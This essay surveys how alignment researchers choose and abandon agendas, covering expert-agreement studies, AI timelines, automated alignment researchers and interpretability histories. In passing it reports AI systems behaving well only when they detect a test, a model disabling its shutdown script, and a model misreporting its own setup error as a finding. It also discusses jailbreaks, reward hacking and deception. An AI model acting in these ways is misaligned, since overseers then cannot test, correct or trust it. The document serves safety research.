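We could learn more about breakthroughs from the evidence on hot streaks if the most cited periods of a career were also the most disruptive. In *Is your hot streak also your most disruptive streak?*, Hongkan Chen, Lutz Bornmann and Yi Bu (2025) tested whether they are, using data on 21,271 economists. They report that the economists' papers were more disruptive during hot streaks than at other times in their careers.

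However, the most disruptive years often came before the most cited ones. An economist who judged a new line of work by its citations might therefore give it up too soon.

Chen and colleagues also found that disruptive work appeared at random points in a career, and that economists who published more were more likely to have a hot streak and to write something disruptive. The second result could arise even if prolific economists were no more talented than others. If each paper has a 2% chance of being highly disruptive, someone who writes 20 papers has a 33% chance of producing at least one, and someone who writes 50 has a 64% chance. Staying with a familiar topic could help in this way if it lets a person write more papers, even if each paper is no more likely to be disruptive.

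The study is correlational and covers one discipline. Higashide and colleagues found that when scientists had their hot streaks in the first fifth of their careers, even the papers in those streaks had low disruption scores compared with papers in other scientists' streaks. Both results can be true, because Chen and colleagues compared periods within a career and Higashide and colleagues compared groups of scientists. A scientist can be more disruptive during a streak than at other times and still be less disruptive than their peers.

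Scientists with late streaks also worked on a narrow range of topics, but their disruption scores were relatively high, while the other group's were low. Higashide and colleagues suggest that the late group took in more varied ideas through large teams and contacts outside their usual circle. If so, counting a scientist's topics would miss their collaborators' exploration.

### Success when the aim is safer systems

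Even a perfect measure of scientific influence would not show whether alignment research makes AI systems safer, which is the main question. Researchers could cite a safety method hundreds of times before discovering that it fails on more capable models. A report that persuades one company to drop a dangerous practice might receive no citations.

The obvious alternative is to ask experts. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well this works for research proposals. They started with 93 proposals by people in an Anthropic fellowship programme and used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have motivated them. They discarded poor questions and added some of their own, which left 45 questions. The model then wrote 135 new proposals for these questions.

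Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, then judged the proposals. Four of them scored each one from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that person's discussion. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. For proposals that answered the same question, the results were:

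| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher was strongly confident after discussing the proposals, which happened in about a fifth of the comparisons. The 83% figure comes from fewer than 20 pairs of proposals.

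Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the evidence, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. More careful reading wouldn't resolve the last two kinds, which resemble the disagreements Kuhn described between schools without a shared paradigm.

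These results may make alignment researchers look more divided than they are. One model wrote all the proposals, so many may have been similar in quality, and experts probably agree less about such proposals than about very good or very bad ones. Each researcher also had only about ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to score about 15 of them and another hour to discuss them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. On the other hand, all ten researchers came from two AI safety organisations, and a more varied group might have disagreed even more.

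For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. In their summary, they report 83% agreement among the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

Language models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the human choice 60% of the time, give or take about ten percentage points. It reached 69% when the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models tended to favour the proposal that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were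 among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so skill at those tests doesn't guarantee good judgement of safety proposals.

Some safety research is easier to judge because it produces a numerical score. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul gives examples such as making models harder to trick into breaking their rules. Other questions are harder to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. People also have to decide which scores are worth improving.

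Agreement among experts doesn't show they are right, either. In 1960, a panel of gastroenterologists would probably have agreed that a proposal to look for bacteria in ulcer patients was poor. Nobody carried out the projects in the TASTE study, so we don't know whether the preferred proposals would have taught researchers more. A funder could test this by supporting both proposals in some pairs, including pairs on which the experts disagreed, and asking people who don't know the original scores to judge the results.

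## How the time available and AI research assistance change the choice

Any way of finding out whether a new line of work is good takes time, including funding two rival proposals and comparing the results. Whether the search is worthwhile therefore depends on how much time is left to use the findings.

Suppose that a researcher's current agenda yields one unit of useful work a year. Testing a new agenda takes a year, in which the researcher produces nothing else, and has a 20% chance of finding a line worth four units a year. If the test fails, the researcher returns to the old agenda. With T years left, staying yields T units, while testing yields on average

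(T − 1) × (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.6 × (T − 1)

This is more than T only if more than about 2.7 years remain. If AI cut the test to a tenth of a year, the average would be 1.6 × (T − 0.1), and testing would be better if more than about 0.27 years, or just over three months, remained.

| Years left | Stay | Test for a year | Test for a tenth of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
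| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.4 | 15.8 |

Even when testing is better on average, it usually leaves the researcher with less than skipping the test would. With three years left, a researcher who spends a year on the test has an 80% chance of ending up with two units instead of three, and a 20% chance of ending up with eight.

The break-even point also depends on which part of the work AI speeds up. If AI doubles the yield of both agendas but the test still takes a year, the break-even point stays at 2.7 years. If AI doubles only the old agenda's yield, it rises to six years.

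Nobody knows how many years remain, but in this example uncertainty favours testing. If two years and ten years are equally likely, staying yields six units on average and a year-long test yields eight. The researcher would have to be about 92% sure of the two-year horizon to prefer staying. However, this calculation assumes a unit of work is equally valuable in both cases. Someone who thinks safety work matters much more if time is short could reasonably give the two-year case extra weight.

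### When AI might take over research

A researcher could run out of time because AI systems do the research better, or because a developer has deployed a dangerous system that nobody can control. Forecasts of AI capabilities give only indirect evidence about either, and they use different milestones.

Some of the earliest predicted dates come from AI companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted a fully automated, multi-agent research system by 2028 (Lermen, 2026). In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. That would leave about two years, which is too short for the year-long test in the example.

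*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system could still be poor at choosing research questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, gives a much later date. Its milestone is a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour to run. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25%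 chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave 2047.

These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because AI could automate AI research long before it can outperform every kind of office worker within a price limit. The automation of research matters more to someone choosing an alignment agenda.

Recent forecasting records also give some reason to expect shorter horizons than the panel's. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. VentureBeat's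 *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

Todd suggests that when company leaders expected something within six months, it tended to take six to 18 months. Applied to a two-year forecast, the same adjustment would give two to six years, which includes the break-even point of 2.7 years. But Todd drew the rule from a short period, and it may not hold for fully automated research, which hasn't happened yet.

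### Work to finish now and work to hand over

If only two years remain, work that produces results soon has an obvious advantage. A theory of agents that needs another 20 years of human effort will not be ready, but a better way to monitor current AI systems might be in use within months. The history of thermometry also suggests that people can't build a shared method quickly, since more than a century separated the early scales from Regnault's tests.

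Vladimir Nesov disputes this conclusion in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. If AI systems become able researchers, they could continue agendas that humans have no hope of finishing. People can direct these systems along a line of research only as well as people themselves understand it, so even partial progress helps. Without that progress, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. Nesov thinks the argument applies particularly to agent foundations and decision theory, which have fewer short-term uses than interpretability or controlling current systems.

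The argument can hold even on a short horizon, but only if somebody assigns AI researchers to the agenda, the agenda is sound, the AI completes it correctly, and people can tell that it has. If each of these has a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance of all four is about 24%.

Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about who would decide what automated researchers work on. One argued that AI companies' leaders would, so anyone with a long-term agenda should make it credible to them now. Another replied that outside researchers can already use leading models for their own projects, and can continue to do so as long as one company keeps selling access. But companies may keep most of their computing power for themselves once automated research becomes valuable. Work on an agenda with few supporters could then depend on how much access those supporters can afford.

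Another reader guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful, because researchers could spend the same hours on monitoring, policy or experiments on existing systems. The reader also worried that a mistaken agenda could lead future AI researchers in the wrong direction, and that theorists have a motive to believe an argument that justifies their current work. Someone else objected that the AI might not be trustworthy.

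Whether people should work on a theory instead of continuing with the known agenda depends on how much their work would add. Suppose a finished theory is worth 40 units, and AI researchers would have a 20% chance of producing it even if people did no more work on it. If two years of human work raises the chance to 24%, the gain is 1.6 units, less than the two units from continuing with the known agenda. If AI researchers would otherwise have had only a 10% chance, raising it to 24% gains 5.6 units. Nesov's case is therefore strongest for agendas that AI researchers would be unlikely to find or develop without help.

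### A test of human guidance

Part of this can be tested now. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to fix in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results.

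The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 has achieved half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined these shares across three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Shares of 80% and 20% combine to 40% instead of the ordinary average of 50%, and a method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero overall.

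The best method for each failure achieved between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of its goal) of the possible improvement. Each of these methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was probably partly luck.

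A second experiment is more relevant to Nesov's argument. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with one of the human ideas as an initial direction and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets performed about the same. Giving each of the five agents in a team a different human idea did not help either.

Human research may still have helped the agents, since both groups read the same survey of earlier work. When the team removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although a single run with each setup is weak evidence. Earlier papers also strongly influenced what the agents tried. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach from one paper.

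Nesov could take this as evidence that published human work directs AI researchers. But it also supports the concern about mistaken agendas, because the agents concentrated on whatever the literature already favoured. A bad choice was easy to correct in this study. On two of the failures, the agents switched training methods once another scored better. An unfinished theory of agency has no comparable score, so agents that inherit a mistaken version may have no reason to abandon it.

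Chen and colleagues also found no link between how widely the agents explored and how well they did. The variety of methods stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while scores rose. In two further runs, the agents could use only ideas that a language model judged novel enough. Benchmark scores were as good or better, but in a separate behavioural audit the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. Exploration may matter less when someone has already chosen the problem and the measure of success.

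An earlier project reached a similar result on a different problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that nine agents closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, in 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automation appeals to them because they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. If that is true across the field, cheap agents could let it keep more lines of work going at once, provided that each line has something the agents can measure.

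### Research without a ready-made score

AI has been less reliable when the task includes deciding what to measure. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models work from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and judged the results by the standards the group applies to its employees. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. They could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into workable experiments.

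In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' responses that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who relied on a pilot like this to test a new agenda could drop a good idea because of a mistake in the setup.

Newer models also fell short a few weeks later. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answered no, based on early results from another Epoch test.

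AI can do a lot when problems are clear and people can check the answers, as in mathematics. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, and VentureBeat describes more in November, some of them solved by a 16-year-old student's automated system. VentureBeat adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Mathematicians had spent decades defining many of these problems, and Wentworth thinks alignment still needs that kind of work.

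### Whether AI use narrows a field

The agents' concentration on familiar methods resembles a pattern in the natural sciences. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) identified about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million published from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

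To measure breadth, the team converted each paper into a vector, so that papers on similar subjects were close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured each batch's diameter. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers also led to 22% less engagement between scientists in later work.

The 4.63% is a difference between two sets of papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole narrowed by that amount. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and they may have added to existing research without replacing any of it. Most of them used older machine learning methods, although Hao and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same pattern with generative AI.

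Their explanation is still relevant to alignment. AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data and had almost no relation to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. In alignment, benchmarks may have a similar effect to plentiful data. If agents can make quick progress on sycophancy but not on a theory of agency, researchers have a reason to move towards studying sycophancy even if they think the theory is more important.

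*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of individual papers, associating AI use with more novel combinations, more novel subjects and more citations. Subject novelty and citations were both high in work that adapted AI to a scientific field. These results are compatible with Hao and colleagues' findings, because each paper can be unusual while the papers together cover a smaller area. For example, a hundred papers could each offer a new way to predict protein structures.

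### Cheaper attempts and unreliable selection

AI clearly speeds up some kinds of in-depth research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either a newer or an older AI model while trying to make a model-training script run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

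If the year-long test in the example became 1.8 times faster, it would take about 0.55 years and be worthwhile with roughly 1.5 years left, instead of 2.7. A tenfold speed-up would lower that threshold much further, to 0.27 years. The pilot compared two AI models, so the speed-up compared with no AI could be larger. But it used a well-defined engineering task, so the speed-up for testing an unfamiliar research agenda could be much smaller.

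Exploring broadly also takes less time when attempts are quick and their results are clear. If a test takes a tenth of a year and has a 20% chance of finding a better line of research, ten independent tests in a year have an 89% chance of finding at least one. An individual researcher could then try several agendas without spending years on each. AI agents may also make it easier to enter an unfamiliar subject by doing some of the technical work, though a newcomer would still need to notice the agents' mistakes.

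Selection hasn't become cheaper to the same extent, and errors in selection can cancel the benefit of faster tests. Suppose that the tenth-of-a-year test misses half of the good lines and approves 40% of the others, which then yield nothing. The average yield after the test is

0.10 × 4 + 0.58 × 1 + 0.32 × 0 = 0.98

units a year. This is below the one unit from the old agenda, so the test is never worthwhile, however much time remains. If the test approved only 10% of the bad lines, the average would be 1.22, and testing would pay with a little over half a year left.

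Neither experts nor language models have proved reliable at comparing safety proposals, so a high error rate is plausible in alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a more serious version of this problem, in which developers use agents to make the case that each new generation of AI is safe. The paper argues that this could persuade people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent tried to sabotage the research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three such runs and also stresses the need for tools to inspect them and judge whether their results are useful.

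One reader of Nesov's post concluded that, if AI assistance is coming soon, people should prioritise finding ways to verify an approach and gathering evidence about whether it can work. A theorist with two years left might therefore spend less time extending the theory and more time specifying which results would show that it had failed. If those results appeared, AI researchers who inherited the theory would have a reason to abandon it.

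## When alignment research programmes persisted and when they changed course

Several alignment programmes have had to decide whether to continue a line of work or give it up. Their histories show what people treated as evidence of failure and how long they waited for it.

### How the field spreads its effort

Arb Research, a research consultancy, publishes an annual "shallow review" of technical AI safety. The third edition covers the year to the end of November 2025. It lists about 70 research agendas, estimates the staff of most of them in full-time equivalents, and collects papers and posts from each. A few entries show how uneven the spread is:

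| Agenda | Estimated staff | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models through training) | over 500 | – |
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Developmental interpretability, which includes singular learning theory | 10–50 | 14 |
| Control (using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned) | 5–50 | 22 |
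| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 5 |

At least 18 of the agendas had ten people or fewer. Eight of these were theoretical, and their upper estimates total 73 people, fewer than the lower estimate for reverse engineering alone.

These counts are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. They also counted some people under several agendas, so the true total for theory could be lower still. On the other hand, they acknowledge that they mostly capture work that someone could already write a paper about, so they may have missed early theoretical research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole technical field has about 600 full-time equivalents, twice its author's estimate for 2022. Arb Research's figure for iterative alignment alone would account for nearly all of them, so the two sources must define the field differently.

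Effort may also be concentrated at one employer. In April 2026, one AI safety researcher guessed that Anthropic employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill rather than headcount. If so, the field may be less diverse than a list of 70 agendas suggests, because colleagues may share mistaken assumptions.

### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few components from a very large set. Researchers hoped that each component, or latent, would match a concept people could recognise.

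Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent most of 2024 on this technique. Nanda, who leads the team, recalled in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* learning little in the first half of that year. The team had been trying to reproduce a model's activity more accurately while using few latents. Perfect accuracy would have been very valuable but wasn't realistic, and nobody knew how much more useful the technique became as the error shrank.

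In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a different kind of test of sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that if the method was ever going to support ambitious goals, it should already let people do something new. They tested it on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules.

The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the model's activity at one layer:

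score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The probe learns its weights from labelled examples and classifies a request as harmful if the score is high enough. A sparse probe does the same using only a few of the autoencoder's latents. The team expected sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe that uses a few meaningful concepts is less likely to learn accidental features of its training data.

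The probes trained on 4,046 examples and then faced 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests that looked harmful. For example, the training data included requests to count the words in a dangerous prompt, while the new data included requests to repeat one in capitals. The results were:

| Probe | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
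| Sparse probe with one latent | Failed to fit | Much worse than the linear probe |
| Sparse probe with about 20 latents | Fitted | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the new data when they used the autoencoders' reconstruction of the activity instead of the original, which suggests that the autoencoders discard relevant information.

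The result could also mean that the model does not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended and the linear probe could be combining many concepts. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders. The team had used them to find accidental differences between the datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removing these differences may have helped the linear probes.

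Smith and colleagues said their probing results alone would not have made them change direction, but other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering models' behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent advantages of autoencoders. Two of its five authors also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two studies are not fully independent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a better method to compare them with, even though they hoped the autoencoders would do better.

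The DeepMind team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. It suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though it did not consider them useless. It said it might return to this research if, for example, there were significant progress on the technique's core problems.

Other people carried on, as the staff and outputs in Arb Research's review show. Their persistence gives the field some protection against the mistake Zollman simulated, in which everyone abandons a good method after misleading early results.

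### The move to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the new approach, in which researchers first choose a goal that matters for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence. They then choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good enough if succeeding at it would make the researchers believe they had come closer to the goal.

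The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Interpretability researchers compared its internal activity on prompts that suggested a test with its activity on prompts that suggested a real user. When they subtracted the difference, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This only partly removed its awareness of being tested, so the true rate could have been higher. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple subtraction, despite years of work on finding cleaner concepts.

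In another case, the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers started with the easiest method, reading the model's written reasoning. The reasoning seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the researchers didn't need to examine its internal activity.

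Proxy tasks can mislead too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that scores perfectly on a benchmark because the models in it openly plan to lie, but misses a model that deceives people strategically. Researchers therefore have to keep checking that the task still tracks the goal.

The team mainly changed which problems it worked on and how it judged success. Its members still used their experience with model internals and with investigating strange behaviour, so the change was smaller than it might sound. They were more like the machine learning researchers who adopted new methods within their own community than like people who moved to an unfamiliar subject.

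### The case for still seeking full understanding

Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, described the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability as "probably dead", but some researchers still pursue it. Leo Gao of OpenAI has argued that understanding a model's computations in detail could help when its behaviour fits several explanations, such as when a model appears safe but might only be pretending.

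Gao also helped develop models that are easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, one of the outputs in Arb Research's review, describes small language models in which training forces almost all connections to zero. Researchers could trace the connections behind simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. These models need far more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability, so the result doesn't show that anyone could understand a leading model this way.

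In another objection to pragmatism, one researcher commented on the DeepMind team's post that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Someone who considers only plans that should work within ten years might never start on such a theory. The commenter also worried that younger safety researchers would give up on understanding intelligence without knowing what they had given up. Another researcher replied that most progress in the world comes from modest steps, and that many people think such steps can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

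*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights. The team disagrees internally about how much of it the field needs, but thinks that some people should do it. It argues that too many researchers already prefer such work because they enjoy it, so the next person should probably be more pragmatic. The dispute is therefore partly about how many researchers should do each kind of work. Arb Research estimates that 100–200 people work on reverse engineering and 30–60 on pragmatic interpretability, which is consistent with the team's view, although the categories overlap.

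Researchers can also pursue the pragmatic aim without choosing a measurable task at the start. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, tends to explore a puzzling behaviour freely and use objective tasks mainly as a final check. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful at this, but doubts that most researchers could safely work this way.

### Three long theoretical commitments

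The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted a mathematical understanding of intelligent agents before anyone built a very powerful one. One of its best-known results, logical induction (2016), is a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It is reliable in the sense that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount. This was a theoretical advance, but it doesn't show how to give a neural network safe goals.

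At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that a newer research push, begun in 2017 and kept mostly private, had largely failed. In January 2024, it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

MIRI gave up on the 2017 research because its leaders no longer had enough hope in it, but its turn to policy depended heavily on how much time it thought remained. Someone who expects more time could accept MIRI's account of its research and still think the theory worth pursuing. Others have continued to work on agent foundations, and the researcher who invoked Newton and Darwin thinks MIRI's founders were wrong to give up on fundamental progress.

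The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose theory group Matolcsi joined, wants to predict what a neural network will do by reasoning about its structure. Researchers usually run the network on a sample of inputs instead, but this works badly for rare events. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing it. ARC hopes that a "heuristic explanation" of the network would reveal the danger. According to Arb Research, ARC is currently aiming for a method that is certifiably at least as accurate as sampling.

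ARC also asked whether suitable explanations exist. Its computational no-coincidence conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit should turn roughly 1,000 of them into outputs that also end in ten zeros. If a circuit did this for none of them, that would be an extraordinary coincidence unless the circuit's structure explained it. The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has a reasonably short explanation that a single efficient procedure can check, and that the same procedure would accept no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits.

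ARC's targets are therefore more exact than those of many alignment agendas, but they did not settle the disagreement between Matolcsi and the people who stayed. Arb Research estimates that at most ten people work on heuristic explanations, and it lists only one critique, Matolcsi's. When so few people understand an agenda's details, few can tell whether a setback is temporary or fatal.

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. Researchers at Timaeus and elsewhere use it to look for distinct stages in a network's training. They hope to notice when dangerous capabilities or values are forming, early enough to intervene. The theory gives each possible solution an approximate score

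F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error and λ, the learning coefficient, is lower for simpler solutions. A Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lowest score. Suppose that a complex solution has an error 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a learning coefficient 5 higher. The complex solution wins when 0.01n is greater than 5 log n, which happens at about 4,200 examples. The learner can therefore switch quite suddenly from one solution to the other.

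Researchers have seen something similar in small networks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* found that networks first learned a general method and later specialised in the tasks they had trained on. Measurements of the learning coefficient were consistent with the theory's explanation, in which the network becomes more accurate but less simple.

Such results give people a reason to stay with the agenda, and Arb Research estimates that 10–50 people do. But developers don't train networks by Bayesian updating, so researchers still have to show how far the theory applies to ordinary training. Success with small networks is also weak evidence that the method would catch a dangerous change in a leading model, which is what the agenda needs to achieve.

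### Whether the ambitious agendas have paid off

The researcher who guessed at Anthropic's share of the talent also judged in April 2026 that ambitious technical research had largely not succeeded. The researcher's examples were ARC's agenda, singular learning theory and attempts to build AI scientists that don't pursue goals of their own. Work on all three was continuing, but none had produced a massive benefit.

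This was one person's quick assessment of about two years of progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had already given a partial answer for interpretability. The team saw real progress and useful applications, though all of them came from a very incomplete understanding of models. They could not rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with more time.

DeepMind's team and MIRI changed course, while ARC and the researchers working on singular learning theory persisted. These cases can't show which strategy is better, because the four also differ in subject, size, funding and access to leading models, and because nobody knows what the DeepMind team would have found if it had stayed with sparse autoencoders.

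Four programmes would also be too few to compare the strategies, even if they were otherwise identical. Suppose changing course raises a programme's chance of a massive success from 10% to 20%. If two programmes persist and two change course, there is still a 52% chance that none succeeds (0.9² × 0.8²). Public accounts are a selective sample too. One commenter thanked Nanda for explaining the team's decision because most people "pivot quietly".

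### Which programmes said in advance when they would stop

DeepMind's team now sets a rule before it starts exploring. It aims to have good evidence within two weeks about whether a direction is working. At the end of an exploratory period, researchers look for a proxy task on which their insights help, ideally with someone from outside the project. If they find none, they can extend the project once, for a fixed time. The team uses the rule to prompt a conscious decision, so people can continue if they see progress, and it accepts that some subjects need longer.

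The team had no such rule during its early work on autoencoders. For the March 2025 test, it chose a task and said what a good result would look like, but did not set a score at which it would stop.

The theoretical programmes had less definite rules for when to change course. ARC's target defines success but sets no time limit for reaching it. MIRI's 2020 announcement was based on its leaders' loss of hope, not on a threshold. Arb Research's review entry on developmental interpretability describes what success would make possible, but not what result would count as failure.

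A hypothetical example shows when a short time limit on each research direction helps. Suppose one direction in ten is good, and a good direction has a 20% chance of showing promise in any two-week period. A researcher who gives each direction four weeks can try 13 in a year and has a 38% chance of finding a good one, compared with two directions and an 18% chance for a researcher who gives each half a year.

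Now suppose that even a good direction needs 12 weeks of groundwork before it shows any promise. The first researcher will never find one, while the second still has a 15% chance. A two-week limit therefore suits experiments on existing models much better than it suits a new mathematical theory.

Theorists could instead set a date for an intermediate result, such as a proof of a special case. They could also name a result that would make them reconsider, such as a counterexample to ARC's conjecture, which would suggest that some surprising behaviour has no explanation of the kind ARC wants.

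### Whether researchers' efforts add up

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack", because talented newcomers tend to start their own direction instead of speeding up someone else's. If an agenda would take one person ten years, a second person might cut that to five by joining, but if they start another ten-year agenda, neither will be ready sooner. On this view, a larger field would not make up for a shortage of time.

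One reply was that Soares had focused on the least settled parts of the field. Several groups already worked on mechanistic interpretability and on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), and both areas had grown considerably. Arb Research later estimated that 100–200 people worked on reverse engineering, which supports this, although people in the same area may still pursue separate ideas.

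The reply also suggested that a direction may be unproductive if its founder has failed for years to persuade anyone to join, and that promising directions should gain followers over time. But popularity is an unreliable sign. Sparse autoencoders attracted many people who built on one another's work, yet the DeepMind team later thought the field had put too much into them. Few researchers supported continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, although it was correct.

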